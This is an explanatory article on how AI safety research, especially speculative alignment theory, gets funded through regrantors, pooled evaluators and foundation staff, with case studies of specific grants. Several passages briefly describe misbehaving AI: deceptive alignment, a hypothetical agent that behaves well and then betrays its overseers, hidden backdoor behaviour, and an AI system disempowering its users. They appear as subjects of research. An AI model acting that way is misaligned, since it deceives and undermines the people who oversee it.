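Lightcone paid each of the five evaluators $20,000. It also spent about eight months of staff time on the round, much of it Habryka's. He took no salary but valued his time at about $700,000 a year to the organisation. The work also distracted Lightcone while FTX was suing it.

Habryka concluded that Lightcone needed about $500,000 a year to keep running rounds, and it had no funder for that. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone it would fund only the work on LessWrong, the discussion website that Lightcone runs, and soon stopped funding that too. The programme ended largely for lack of money, which Habryka found ironic because its purpose was to distribute money.

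Half a million dollars is about 5% of the roughly $10 million that Lightspeed distributed, which doesn't seem extravagant for judging 600 requests. But Tallinn's money went to the projects, and Lightspeed charged no fee to cover its costs. Lightspeed paid its evaluators, while Manifund relied on volunteers. The paid evaluators completed the round, but Lightspeed could not afford another.

### Lightcone Commons

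In the summer of 2026 Habryka launched a successor, Lightcone Commons, which uses a version of the same method and plans to run a round every three months. He told Chen that Lightspeed had been mostly about giving applicants a good experience, and that his priority now was to explain to funders what they would gain from taking part.

He had also become dissatisfied with SFF. Applicants normally needed a speculation grant to compete on equal terms in the main round, though Recommenders could make exceptions. In 2026 SFF stopped speculation grants to advocacy organisations. Habryka told Chen that this affected about 25 groups, and guessed that it had delayed between $3 million and $10 million of grants. He said this finally pushed him to build an alternative. The new platform does not require a speculation grant, which should also help theorists, since a project that no speculation grantor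 understands can still go straight to the evaluators.

The platform also changes how evaluators share costs. Under Lightspeed's rule, evaluators split equally any part of a grant that they all wanted to fund. Under the new rule, they split it in proportion to their budgets. If A has $300,000, B has $100,000, and both want to give M its $40,000, A now pays $30,000 and B pays $10,000, instead of $20,000 each. An evaluator with a small budget and unusual tastes therefore keeps more of it for projects that nobody else wants to fund. If one evaluator would fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 and the second evaluator pays the last $50,000 alone.

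Funders rank evaluators much as evaluators rank projects. A donor might trust one evaluator with the first million dollars, then divide the next million between that evaluator and another. Funders can also rank projects directly. Nobody can block a grant that somebody else wants to make. Habryka promises "no vetoes or constraints" on recommendations in his announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Projects like T in the earlier example can therefore still get funded, but nobody can stop a mistaken enthusiast.

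On the new platform, Lightcone Commons, an evaluator can ignore whole subjects. Someone who knows alignment theory could rank only theory projects, and any funder who trusted that person could fund the whole list. In 2023, by contrast, a theory project depended on the interests of a small panel of generalists. SFF expects its Recommenders to at least skim every application in a round, which Habryka called "insane" in his conversation with Chen. Mowshowitz, who signed up as an evaluator for the first Lightcone Commons round, had found the 2026 SFF round close to breaking down. More than 200 applications remained after an initial filter, and evaluating them was supposed to take about 30 hours.

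Such a specialist may not attract much money, however. Donors decide whom to rely on by reading evaluators' explanations and watching their debates, and Habryka suggests that a donor who doesn't already trust an evaluator should set aside about ten hours for this. Few donors could judge an evaluator's reasoning about mathematical theory in that time, so they may rely on reputation instead, as with Manifund's regrantors.

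Lightcone Commons charges a 5% fee, of which 3% goes to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice the funders follow. On $20 million of grants, roughly what Habryka expected from the first round, the platform would receive $600,000 and evaluators $400,000, before any discounts for large donors. A single round could cover the $500,000 a year that Lightspeed had lacked. The fee gives evaluators a reason to do the work well, but also to please donors, since their pay rises with the money donors direct through them. Lightspeed's flat payment of $20,000 had no such effect.

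Habryka named Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz as two of the largest funders of the first round. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has made more than a billion dollars of grants through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. His money could now go to projects that the foundation's staff had not picked. The Long-Term Future Fund and the related AI Risk Mitigation Fund each planned to contribute about $2 million. The group of funders is broader than in 2023, when Tallinn was the main funder, although Habryka thought that even the smaller donors would probably care mostly about risks from AI.

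Applicants answer four questions, about their work, their use of the money, the people involved and logistics. The platform also imports recent applications to Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and evaluators can recommend projects that never applied anywhere. A donor with a particular interest can set up a separate way to apply. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications to a fund sponsored by Ought, a non-profit that has worked on using AI to improve reasoning, and also enters them in the standard round. A donor who wanted more alignment theory could presumably do the same.

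Applications for the first round closed on 22 August 2026. By mid-November the platform had decided the grants and published a report on the round, but the grants are far too recent to show whether the new rules select better theory than the old ones. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* says that funders may publish the grants they make, and that evaluators may publish their funding orders, including how much of each recommendation the round filled. Neither has to, whereas Manifund requires its regrantors to publish their reasons.

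## The case for leaving such bets to full-time grantmakers

Manifund and Lightspeed both allowed a single enthusiastic part-time grantmaker to fund a project that nobody else wanted to fund. Critics can argue that speculative theory needs more scrutiny than other research, because no early experiment will show that a grant was a bad choice, and that only full-time grantmakers have time for that scrutiny.

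### A thorough review of alignment theory

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered a large grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI was then working mainly on "Agent Foundations", a mathematical research agenda that includes the question of when a machine can trust its own reasoning. MIRI submitted five recent papers and results. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, divided up the four written papers, with two advisers reading each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

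With one exception, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead, partly because it thought its own assessment might be wrong.

No regrantor could organise a review like that. But the episode also shows that theory is hard to judge, even with plenty of time. Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone qualified to review one of the papers. A draft by Kosoy, whom the Long-Term Future Fund later supported, got very mixed reviews. MIRI (2016) replied that two of the papers had led directly to "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It considered this a much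 more significant result, and thought the importance of the earlier papers might have been hard to see from the papers alone.

A year later the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* cites as a main reason one outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left the foundation sceptical. So after an unusually careful process, full-time staff raised their support largely because of one enthusiast, as a regrantor might have done at the start. A critical forum post, *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, objected that the reviewer was anonymous and the explanation extremely brief. Manifund's rule of publishing the regrantor's name and reasons would have answered much of that complaint.

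Open Philanthropy recommended another $10.4 million for MIRI in 2019 and 2020. In December 2020, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2024). The push was separate from the agenda Open Philanthropy had reviewed, and the researchers came to this conclusion themselves after more than three years of work.

### Less time for each grant

Joel Becker's *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* gives a rare estimate of a regrantor's hours. Becker made eight grants in 2023 and thinks they would have taken about 59 hours if he hadn't spent extra time on the work for fun. That is about seven hours per grant, including time spent on proposals he turned down. Dewey spent more time on one research agenda than Becker estimates for all eight grants.

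Becker avoided grants that required choosing one AI safety agenda over another, and left some projects he liked to funders with more expertise. A generalist who followed his example would fund very little theory. A specialist like Hubinger needs less time to evaluate theory, because he already knows much of what Dewey had to learn.

Full-time grantmakers also do more than accept or reject proposals. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) describes two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, where grantmakers could help applicants improve their plans, make half of a grant conditional on milestones, or recruit founders for an organisation that didn't yet exist. But Hazell warns that the job has a broad remit, involves a good deal of deference to others, and doesn't suit people who want to spend six months on one research question. A full-time grantmaker may therefore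 understand a particular theory less well than a regrantor who works on it.

Manifund (2025) argues that regrantors can offer more help after a grant because staff at larger funders are each responsible for hundreds of grants. But in its review of 2023, it found that regrantors had little contact with recipients after funding them. Leopold Aschenbrenner was among the exceptions. He gave $200,000 for language-model experiments supervised by the researcher Ethan Perez, and another $200,000 two months later after seeing their progress. A theorist may have nothing comparable to show after two months, which makes staged funding harder for any grantmaker, full-time or not.

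In the comments on Manifund's launch, Ozzie Gooen suggested a compromise: regrantors could lead small teams and share one full-time investigator, who would gather information, check on recipients and keep a list of expert advisers. He thought much of the value of grantmaking came from relationships lasting three to ten years or more, and he generally preferred sizeable organisations to tiny ones. Austin Chen was open to hiring an investigator but wasn't sure what regrantors would then do besides find projects. For grants below about $20,000, he leaned towards speed over teamwork.

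Manifund's unsuccessful application to Open Philanthropy included money for a full-time grantmaker to evaluate grants and regrantors. That person could have done the missing follow-up, though one generalist could hardly have judged the mathematics. Gooen's preference for larger organisations would also exclude many theorists, who often work alone or in very small groups.

### Funding friends and colleagues

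Another commenter at the launch pointed out that regrantors are much more likely to fund people in their own networks. Manifund's staff agreed that the first group of regrantors was too concentrated around San Francisco. Hubinger's mentoring of Hoogland gave him both private information and a possible reason to favour him, and an outsider cannot easily separate the two. Open Philanthropy tried to limit such bias in 2016 when it asked MIRI for work by newer staff, partly because Christiano might have collaborated on older papers.

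The sharpest complaint at launch was about the $50,000 budget of Rachel Weinberg, who built Manifund's website and had recently married Chen. An anonymous commenter said she lacked experience and that the choice looked like favouritism. Chen replied that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her, that he and Weinberg had budgets so they could test the site by using it, and that the main donor knew. He invited critics to judge her grants. Weinberg wrote that she had been reluctant and would not have been hired as a grantmaker elsewhere, but that making grants had helped her improve the site.

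Some commenters thought $10,000 would have been enough for testing. Chen disagreed, because $10,000 might cover only one or two months of someone's salary. This is a good argument for letting staff make real grants, but a weaker one for the full $50,000, since small contributions to several projects would also have tested most of the site.

### The grants that fitted badly

The three grants that Richardson later singled out as poor fits all went to established organisations. One was from the regrantor Dan Hendrycks to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he runs. Richardson thought the money was reasonably spent, but that a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's own work could have given directly to the centre. Hendrycks objected to the example because the publication had existed for only a couple of weeks.

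Richardson worried that other funders could learn little from the grant to Epoch AI because its benchmark was confidential, and that the benchmark might help companies build more capable AI. He also thought SaferAI might be growing too fast for its fairly inexperienced leaders.

Chen noticed that such grants tended to be large, to go to organisations that already had plenty of money, and to come from a single, very busy regrantor. He didn't want to turn these observations into rules, because most Manifund grants have only one backer and good regrantors are often busy. Becker had made a similar criticism of the 2023 programme, in which more than 30% of the money went to MATS, Apollo Research and the Long-Term Future Fund. Becker didn't think any of them especially benefited from regranting.

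None of Richardson's three examples is alignment theory, so they reveal little about whether Hubinger should give a small team of theorists its first grant.

### One enthusiast against many sceptics

An invented example shows why a critic might still worry about theory. Suppose 10 of 100 theory proposals are good and the rest are worthless. Few people understand the subject, so each judge has only a 20% chance of wanting to fund a good proposal and a 10% chance of wanting to fund a worthless one. Suppose also that the judges form their opinions independently.

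| Who decides | Good projects funded | Worthless projects funded | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of a five-person committee | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Any one of 14 regrantors who all read everything | 9.6 | 69.4 | 12% |
| One regrantor who knows the applicant and spots a good project 60% of the time | 6 | 9 | 40% |

The committee wastes little money but misses almost every good project, while the 14 regrantors find nearly all the good ones but spend most of their money on bad ones. In the last row, private information makes a regrantor's choices almost as reliable as the committee's, and about ten times as many good projects get funded. But if friendship also raised the regrantor's chance of backing a worthless project to 30%, only 18% of the funded projects would be good.

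The case for funding theory through regrantors therefore depends on their having useful private information and not being misled by it. Becker's experience suggests that such information can run out quickly. Only one of his eight grants, to Robert Long, came from private knowledge he would have had anyway. He thought it was by far his best grant, and that his returns fell steeply after about the first $10,000, though his later grants were still worth making. Beyond that point, he wrote, donors were betting on his taste. Even so, he became more confident in regrantors' skill relative to that of centralised grantmakers.

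### Whether the theory is worth funding at all

Gooen's concerns are about how grantmakers decide. Someone could accept Manifund's answers to all of them and still think speculative theory is a poor use of money, no matter who chooses the projects.

Dewey and two colleagues at Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, tentatively held this view of MIRI's main agenda in 2016. Their advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) now says transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, so by the advisers' reasoning the objection is now stronger. The objection applies less to developmental interpretability, which studies the neural networks that deep learning produces.

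In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, reports that his team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks and towards problems on which experiments can measure progress. He encourages other researchers to do the same. Nanda is also a Manifund regrantor, so preferring testable work doesn't imply opposing a system in which individuals decide on grants.

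A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. That is a good reason not to require every theorist to explain in advance how their work will be used, but it doesn't help a funder choose between theorists, most of whom will not produce work of that importance.

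Some grantmakers take the opposite view to Dewey's. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* favours technical research ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems, because its author expects catastrophe if alignment theory stays near its current level. On that view, research that works well on today's models could be the worse investment. MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team (MIRI, 2024). One reader, who thought MIRI had become mostly an advocate for pausing AI, objected that the point of a pause is to use the extra time for something, such as this research.

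### Coefficient Giving gets faster

Speed used to be one of regranting's clearest advantages, but Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for the institute he founded, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. In 2023, Manifund expected its own grants to take up to two weeks.

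But Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, and Coefficient Giving presumably chose a favourable example. The foundation is also moving towards bigger grants, including $160 million for the alignment organisation Resolution. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants worth about $400 million, while Manifund made 234 grants worth about $6 million. The averages are about $1.8 million and $26,000. An unknown theorist who needs $30,000 can't assume that Coefficient Giving will handle a much smaller request as quickly.

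Coefficient Giving also expects to keep refusing some good proposals, and says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Hazell regularly saw proposals that might have cleared the bar get rejected or wait too long because the foundation had too few staff. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, agreed that it had too few grantmakers, but said that when it looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones ready for funding. Both accounts can be true, since Hazell worked on governance and was describing a lower standard than excellence. A foundation may also have trouble finding the projects it missed if nobody on its staff knows the people involved.

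Manifund now has competition for small, fast grants too. Manifund's *Find funding fast* recommends two other quick funders and describes a programme run by Leo Gao, who gives $10,000 grants for unusual ideas that others might hesitate to fund. Like regranting, Gao's programme is fast because one person decides.

Coefficient Giving's changes also weaken part of the case for full-time staff. Its 2016 review of MIRI was impressive because many people spent a long time on it. If two people can approve a grant in 12 days, the process is much closer to regranting, though professionals run it and have far more money to give.

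### Where the three positions part

| Point in dispute | Single regrantors | Pooled evaluators | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Knowing applicants personally reveals good projects that a form would miss. | Several evaluators and their references know more than one person does. | Personal knowledge soon runs out and is hard to separate from favouritism. |
| Scrutiny | Public reasons let anyone criticise a grant. | Evaluators compare many projects and can challenge one another. | Staff have time to commission reviews and follow up. |
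| Counterfactual effect | Regrantors fund people whom larger funders have not noticed or cannot support. | Unusual projects get another chance to find one strong supporter. | Larger funders miss few excellent projects, and more staff would find them. |
| Results | A few great successes can pay for many failures. | Later rounds can give more money to evaluators who chose well. | Theory takes so long to test that early success may reflect reputation or luck. |

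## Theory projects that Manifund regrantors chose, and their reasons

In 2023 Manifund's regrantors funded three projects in speculative alignment theory. Four regrantors funded Jesse Hoogland's team to study developmental interpretability. Evan Hubinger also paid two mathematics students to define disempowerment, and Adam Gleave paid for a guide to the mathematics behind Hoogland's project. A fourth theory project on the site, a proof about the limits of testing AI systems, got $6,000 from ordinary donors. The regrantors' published reasons give a rough idea of whether they were judging the research or the researchers.

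### The mathematics behind developmental interpretability

Hoogland's team wanted to apply singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over about 20 years. The AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and a member of the team, had first proposed using it for alignment.

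What a neural network does depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian statistician would not pick a single setting of the weights, but would spread probability over all the settings and move it towards those that predict the data well. Suppose we divide the settings into regions, so that networks in the same region behave in roughly the same way. Watanabe's formula gives the free energy, F, of each region:

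F ≈ nL + λ log n

In this formula, n is the number of training samples, L is the average error per sample (the loss) of the best network in the region, and λ is the region's complexity (the learning coefficient). The logarithm is natural. A region's probability is proportional to e^(−F), so regions with lower free energy are more probable.

The term nL penalizes error. The other term depends on the volume of settings around the best network whose loss is nearly as low. The volume with loss within a small amount ε of the best shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. With n samples, settings whose loss exceeds the best by much more than 1/n become very unlikely. The remaining volume is therefore about n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

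λ measures complexity, as a network with one weight, w, can illustrate. If the extra loss is w², values of w from −0.01 to 0.01 keep the loss within 0.0001 of its minimum, and λ is 1/2. If the extra loss is w⁴, values from −0.1 to 0.1 do, and λ is 1/4. The second loss valley is flatter, so more settings do nearly as well as the best one, and it counts as simpler. Textbook statistics assumes valleys like w², in which every weight adds 1/2 to the complexity. This assumption fails for neural networks because many of their weights can change together without affecting what the network does. Two regions of the same network can therefore differ greatly in complexity.

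Suppose one region contains simple networks with a loss of 0.50 and a complexity of 2, and another contains more accurate networks with a loss of 0.49 and a complexity of 10.

| Samples | Free energy, simple region | Free energy, accurate region | More probable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 513.8 | 559.1 | Simple |
| 6,000 | 3,017.4 | 3,027.0 | Simple |
| 7,100 | 3,567.7 | 3,567.7 | About equal |
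| 8,000 | 4,018.0 | 4,009.9 | Accurate |
| 20,000 | 10,019.8 | 9,899.0 | Accurate |

The accurate region has 0.01 less loss per sample, but its extra complexity adds 8 log n to its free energy. These two effects balance near 7,100 samples. Because probability depends exponentially on free energy, the shift from the simple region to the accurate one is abrupt, which physicists call a phase transition. At 6,000 samples the simple region is about 15,000 times as probable as the accurate one, and at 8,000 the accurate region is about 3,300 times as probable as the simple one.

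Hoogland's team thought that networks acquire much of their internal structure in such transitions. If so, researchers might be able to detect when a new ability forms and study it then, which could be easier than analyzing a fully trained network.

But the formula describes how a Bayesian's beliefs change as data accumulates. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a single setting of the weights in small steps, and the formula doesn't guarantee that this process goes through the same transitions. *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, an introduction for alignment researchers, states that Watanabe had rigorously proved the core theorems, but that their exact meaning for modern deep learning and their use for alignment were still speculative. Timaeus, the organisation that grew out of the project, warned in its launch post that simple measurements could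 miss the transitions, and planned to begin with small systems where researchers could definitely show that transitions exist.

### What six months were meant to show

According to the Manifund proposal, the team would look for transitions in two kinds of system that researchers already partly understood. The first was a "toy model of superposition", a tiny network that stores more features than it has neurons. The second was a language model that develops induction heads, components that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

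For each model, the team would track the loss and two quantities from singular learning theory during training, looking for signs of a transition. At each transition, it would sort the weights into what mathematicians call "state" variables, which jump, and "control" variables, which drive the jump. It would then work out what the network was computing at that point and compare the result with structures that other researchers had found in fully trained networks. The team would write up its findings as conference or journal papers.

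This plan made the project easier to test than most alignment theory. If networks with known internal structure had developed that structure without any detectable transition, that would have been evidence against the main hypothesis. Success would have established much less, since transitions in small networks might have no counterpart in large ones, and researchers who could detect them still wouldn't know how to make an AI system safe.

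The proposal's team expected six months of evidence to "confirm" that the approach was viable. They also expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years, and a place among the main branches of technical alignment research within a few years. They thought the risk of speeding up AI capabilities was low for the next year but were less sure about later. They declined to publish the ways it could happen and planned a confidential assessment instead.

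### Four contributions to one project

Hubinger gave $100,000, Ryan Kidd gave $20,000, and Marcus Abramovitch, who runs a cryptocurrency trading fund, gave $10,000. That leaves about $13,200 of the $143,200 total as Rachel Weinberg's contribution. She had offered to add 10% to what others gave, and Hubinger accepted. Such an offer slightly reduces funder chicken, because a regrantor who waits for someone else to pay also gives up the matching money.

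Kidd wrote the fullest explanation. He hoped the research would eventually help people predict dangerous developments in AI systems, such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to hide different goals. He also cited the support of Hubinger and the machine learning researcher David Krueger for the team, and said that Hoogland had impressed him as a participant in MATS and Murfet at a conference in Australia. Kidd thought the project could also give physicists and mathematicians a way into AI safety and help establish the field in Australia.

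Kidd admitted that after reading several of the team's posts and watching several talks, he still didn't entirely grasp the research direction. He could have spent longer on it but felt "more than confident enough" to recommend $20,000, 40% of his budget. Hoogland had told him that a paper cost about $40,000, roughly a research assistant's salary for a year, so Kidd funded half a paper and invited other regrantors to fund the other half. The team had also said it needed the money within a week to hire another assistant.

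Abramovitch was a less obvious supporter, since he writes on his Manifund profile that people solve problems by working on them directly, and he is wary of "armchair philosophizing". But he also says he will fund a smart, capable person he knows and trusts even when he can't properly assess the research. He decided against a further grant once the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the team $500,000.

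*Reviewing AI safety regranting*, another version of Richardson's review of past grants, adds that other theorists endorsed the agenda too, including Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, who is also known for mathematical work on agents. Their endorsements count for more than a generalist's would, because the main doubt was whether the mathematics would be useful.

### Two definitions of disempowerment

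Damiano Fornasiere, a doctoral student in mathematics, and Pietro Greiner, a master's student, wanted to spend six months looking for a mathematical definition of what it means for one agent to disempower another. According to Manifund's *Agency and (Dis)Empowerment*, Hubinger suggested that they apply and gave the full $60,000. Half would support the two students, $10,000 would pay for trips to London, and $20,000 would cover tax. They planned to write a paper with the researcher Reuben Adams and with Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and Jonathan Richens of Google DeepMind.

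The students used causal models, which represent agents' decisions and their outcomes as variables and show which variables influence others. With a good definition of disempowerment, a developer could detect it in such a model and train AI systems to avoid it. The proposal included two preliminary definitions of one agent disempowering another.

One form of disempowerment is a loss of decision-making power. B disempowers A in this sense if a different policy by B would let A make a different decision and be better off. For example, an AI system running a company's accounts might block every payment above $1,000. The manager's best response is to make many small payments, but if the system allowed large ones, the manager would make a single large payment and the company would gain.

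The other definition covers people who have control but have to keep exercising it. Suppose the same system cuts off the company's internet connection unless the manager confirms every hour that it should stay on. The manager can always keep the connection, but if the connection were guaranteed, the manager could spend the day on something at least as useful.

Taken literally, the first definition is much too broad. Under it, a shop would disempower its customers by charging for anything, since they would take more and be better off if everything were free. A usable definition would need some baseline for what B could reasonably have done instead. The second definition has a similar problem, because nearly everyone has to work for things they would rather have guaranteed. The students presented both definitions as first results and planned to use the six months to find better ones and to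 establish exact criteria for detecting disempowerment in a causal model.

Hubinger's explanation relied more on the project's mentors than on the theory's promise. His general policy was to fund independent research by junior people only if a mentor with a solid record would oversee it, and this project had several. He had reservations about mathematical definitions of agency because it was unclear how anyone would use them, but he thought they might help in building tests of how agentic a model is. He saw little risk of harm, though the students pointed out that anyone with a precise definition of something bad can train a system to do it.

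Fornasiere and Greiner's account shows the $60,000, a further $250 for the same project, and $10,000 in 2024 to help them move to Montreal. The $10,000 came from Adam Gleave, who runs the research non-profit FAR AI. Gleave was sceptical of the theory they were going to work on, an attempt to support an "AI Scientist" agenda. He suspected that the more ambitious versions were intractable and that the easier ones avoided the hard parts of the safety problem. He funded the move anyway because it let two people work in person with their new colleagues for three months at low cost, and enough other people were excited by the agenda.

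### A guide to singular learning theory

Gleave reasoned similarly in 2023, when he gave Matthew Farrugia-Roberts $10,530 to write introductory material and a literature review on singular learning theory. The grant paid for six weeks of work at an annual rate of $91,260. Farrugia-Roberts had studied the subject for his master's thesis, taught a good deal, and already collected the relevant papers. Many alignment researchers had suddenly become interested in the theory, and a good guide would save them time.

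Gleave wrote that the grant was "definitely not me endorsing singular learning theory". In the theory's favor, he argued that traditional statistical learning theory makes wrong predictions about deep networks, so the field needs a replacement. But he said that grand theories of deep learning appear every so often and rarely work out, citing the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of very wide networks that had recently been fashionable. He was also cautious because singular learning theory had existed for decades before machine learning researchers took much notice.

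Gleave thought that if the theory did explain neural networks, it would probably make AI safer. Engineers can build something that works most of the time by trial and error, but strong guarantees usually require a theory, so understanding should help people who want reliable systems more than people who only want capable ones. It would still help both, which he considered a real risk.

Funding a guide made sense given Gleave's doubts. A clear account would let more researchers take up the theory if it was useful, and help capable critics find out sooner if it wasn't. Gleave also risked less money, about a tenth of what Hubinger gave Hoogland's team.

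In 2024 Gleave gave far more to the same line of research. Timaeus asked for $670,000 for *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a project to apply the learning coefficient to practical problems, including how deeply safety training changes a model and how to detect hidden "backdoor" behaviour. The project raised $80,680, including $50,000 from Gleave. He praised the team's organisation, output and distinctive vision, but said he still didn't understand the theory well enough to judge it and didn't want others to defer to him on it. If the approach was a dead end, he expected the team to notice and move on. He had become more confident in Timaeus over the year, but apparently not in singular learning theory. He also disclosed that he was an informal adviser to Timaeus and that its founder worked from FAR AI's office.

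### A proof funded by ordinary donors

Alexander Bistagne, in *Proving Computational Hardness of Verifying Alignment Desirata*, asked for $6,000 to write up an argument he called "Alignment is Hard". The initial money came from three donations by individuals, of $1,000, $1,200 and $3,800, and none came from regrantors.

The argument builds on Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose we had a test that could decide, for every possible AI agent, whether it will ever betray us. We could then take any program P and build an agent that runs P one step at a time in the background, behaves well while P is running, and betrays us if P stops. This agent would betray us only if P stops, so we could use the test to decide whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the test can't exist.

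Bistagne wanted to make this precise for agents whose code never changes, in environments that a computer can simulate. The result would hold only in the worst case, so an engineer could still prove things about a particular agent, especially one designed to make proofs easy, and a test that sometimes answered "don't know" could still be useful. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, later argued more broadly that no algorithm can decide whether a system that can run arbitrary programs has a given non-trivial alignment property on all inputs.

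Anton Makiievskyi offered the first $1,000 and asked what the regrantors thought. Some reviewers in another funding network had liked the idea, and he thought $6,000 was worth a try, though he wouldn't have backed the $40,000 version that Bistagne also described. Greg Colbourn, who pledged enough for the project to go ahead, hoped that research like this would help establish that large language models are uncontrollable and so lead to a moratorium on the most advanced ones. Bistagne similarly hoped that computer scientists, once convinced, might be able to "throw the brakes on" dangerous projects.

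Colbourn therefore valued the proof partly as a means of persuasion. None of the regrantors mentioned persuasion when discussing the other 2023 theory projects. One weakness of using the proof this way is that an AI company can accept the theorem and reply that it needs to verify only its own system. Austin Chen, who approved the grant for Manifund, wasn't familiar with Bistagne's work but found the donors' support heartening. Bistagne had no mentor, which would have counted against him under Hubinger's policy.

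### Larger doubts and smaller sums after 2023

In 2024 Kidd granted $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that helps experienced academics from other fields to work on AI safety and chooses the theorists itself. He admired results including Adam Shai's use of computational mechanics, a branch of physics, to study what happens inside AI models, and Martín Soto's work on decision theory. He wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that regrantors were well placed to endorse speculative basic research, but that he didn't really know how to evaluate it and would rather defer to experts, whom PIBBSS could supply.

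The original donor relied on Manifund to pick regrantors, Manifund relied on Kidd, and Kidd relied on PIBBSS to choose the researchers. This may be the best way to get money to people who understand the work, but it makes a regrantor's job look more like finding good institutions than judging theory. Kidd hadn't examined how PIBBSS selected applicants, and he worried that it might abandon "weird ideas" for mainstream interpretability, where money was easier to find. He also thought that his grant wouldn't make much difference to an organisation with a large budget and a good record. He gave the minimum needed for the fundraising to succeed and left room for others to contribute.

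In the 2025 programme, which ran until June 2026, the list of grants on Manifund includes five recognisable theory projects.

| Project | Total from regrantors | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal research and interventions | $80,000 | Thomas Larsen ($40,000), Lauren Mangla ($30,000), Ryan Kidd ($10,000) |
| Synthesizing standalone world-models | $40,000 | Thomas Larsen |
| PIBBSS | $25,000 | Gavin Leech |
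| Groundless Alignment Residency | $15,000 | Richard Ngo |
| Virtue-ethical rationality and training dynamics | $10,000 | Gavin Leech |

The list also includes acausal interactions. For example, two copies of the same program, in separate rooms, must each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Neither choice can affect the other, and defecting pays more whatever the other copy does. But because the copies run the same code, they will make the same choice, so each will get either $3 or $1. Some decision theorists conclude that each copy should cooperate. Others reply that a choice should depend only on what it can cause.

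Advanced AI systems might face such choices involving other agents that they can predict but never contact. The project's stated aim is to ensure they don't "mess up" these interactions. Experiments can show how a language model reasons about the two rooms, but not whether a distant, unobservable agent has responded as the theory predicts.

Larsen, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, called the project very promising and credited the team with some of "the clearest thoughts in the world about acausal interactions". He had also asked several people he trusted in the field for references, and all were positive. This is a reasonable way to assess a team from outside, but few people work on acausal interactions, and those who do have probably already decided that the subject is worthwhile. They can tell a funder who thinks clearly about it, but they are poorly placed to judge whether $80,000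 would be better spent on something else.

Larsen also gave $40,000 to Thane Ruthenis, who wants to build an AI's model of the world as a separate object that people can read, instead of leaving it mixed with an agent's goals inside a neural network. Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, supported the Groundless residency for conceptual alignment researchers.

Regrantors helped fund Gavin Leech's survey of AI safety research in 2024, and by 2025 he was a regrantor himself. He gave $10,000 to the philosopher Peli Grietzer, who wanted to know whether the later stages of training could give an AI system values that sustain themselves. Grietzer's model for such values is a practice like mathematics, in which people who care about good work keep up the standards that lead to more of it.

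The reasons Leech gave on Manifund depend heavily on private knowledge. Grietzer's proposal was so far from technical machine learning that it would normally have worried Leech, but they had worked together on two research papers, and Leech had seen that Grietzer was careful and capable at experiments. A stranger reading the proposal would not have known this, which Leech offered as one possible reason the usual funders had said no. The cost was also low, at a rate of $40,000 for a year's full-time work. Leech's main worry was that Grietzer might not do enough to spread the results. Leech also disclosed a conflict of interest, because Grietzer had worked on several projects at Leech's company.

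### The theorist whom regrantors did not fund

In April 2025 Manifund's home page advertised a project by Vanessa Kosoy on the mathematical theory of agents with limited computing power. Regrantors made 146 grants between that month and June 2026, none of them to this project. A related proposal by Paul Rapoport, *Grant for Research into Infrabayesian Physicalism (GRIP)*, raised nothing. Rapoport had offered to write a readable account of infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's method for reasoning with sets of probability distributions when no single one can describe the world.

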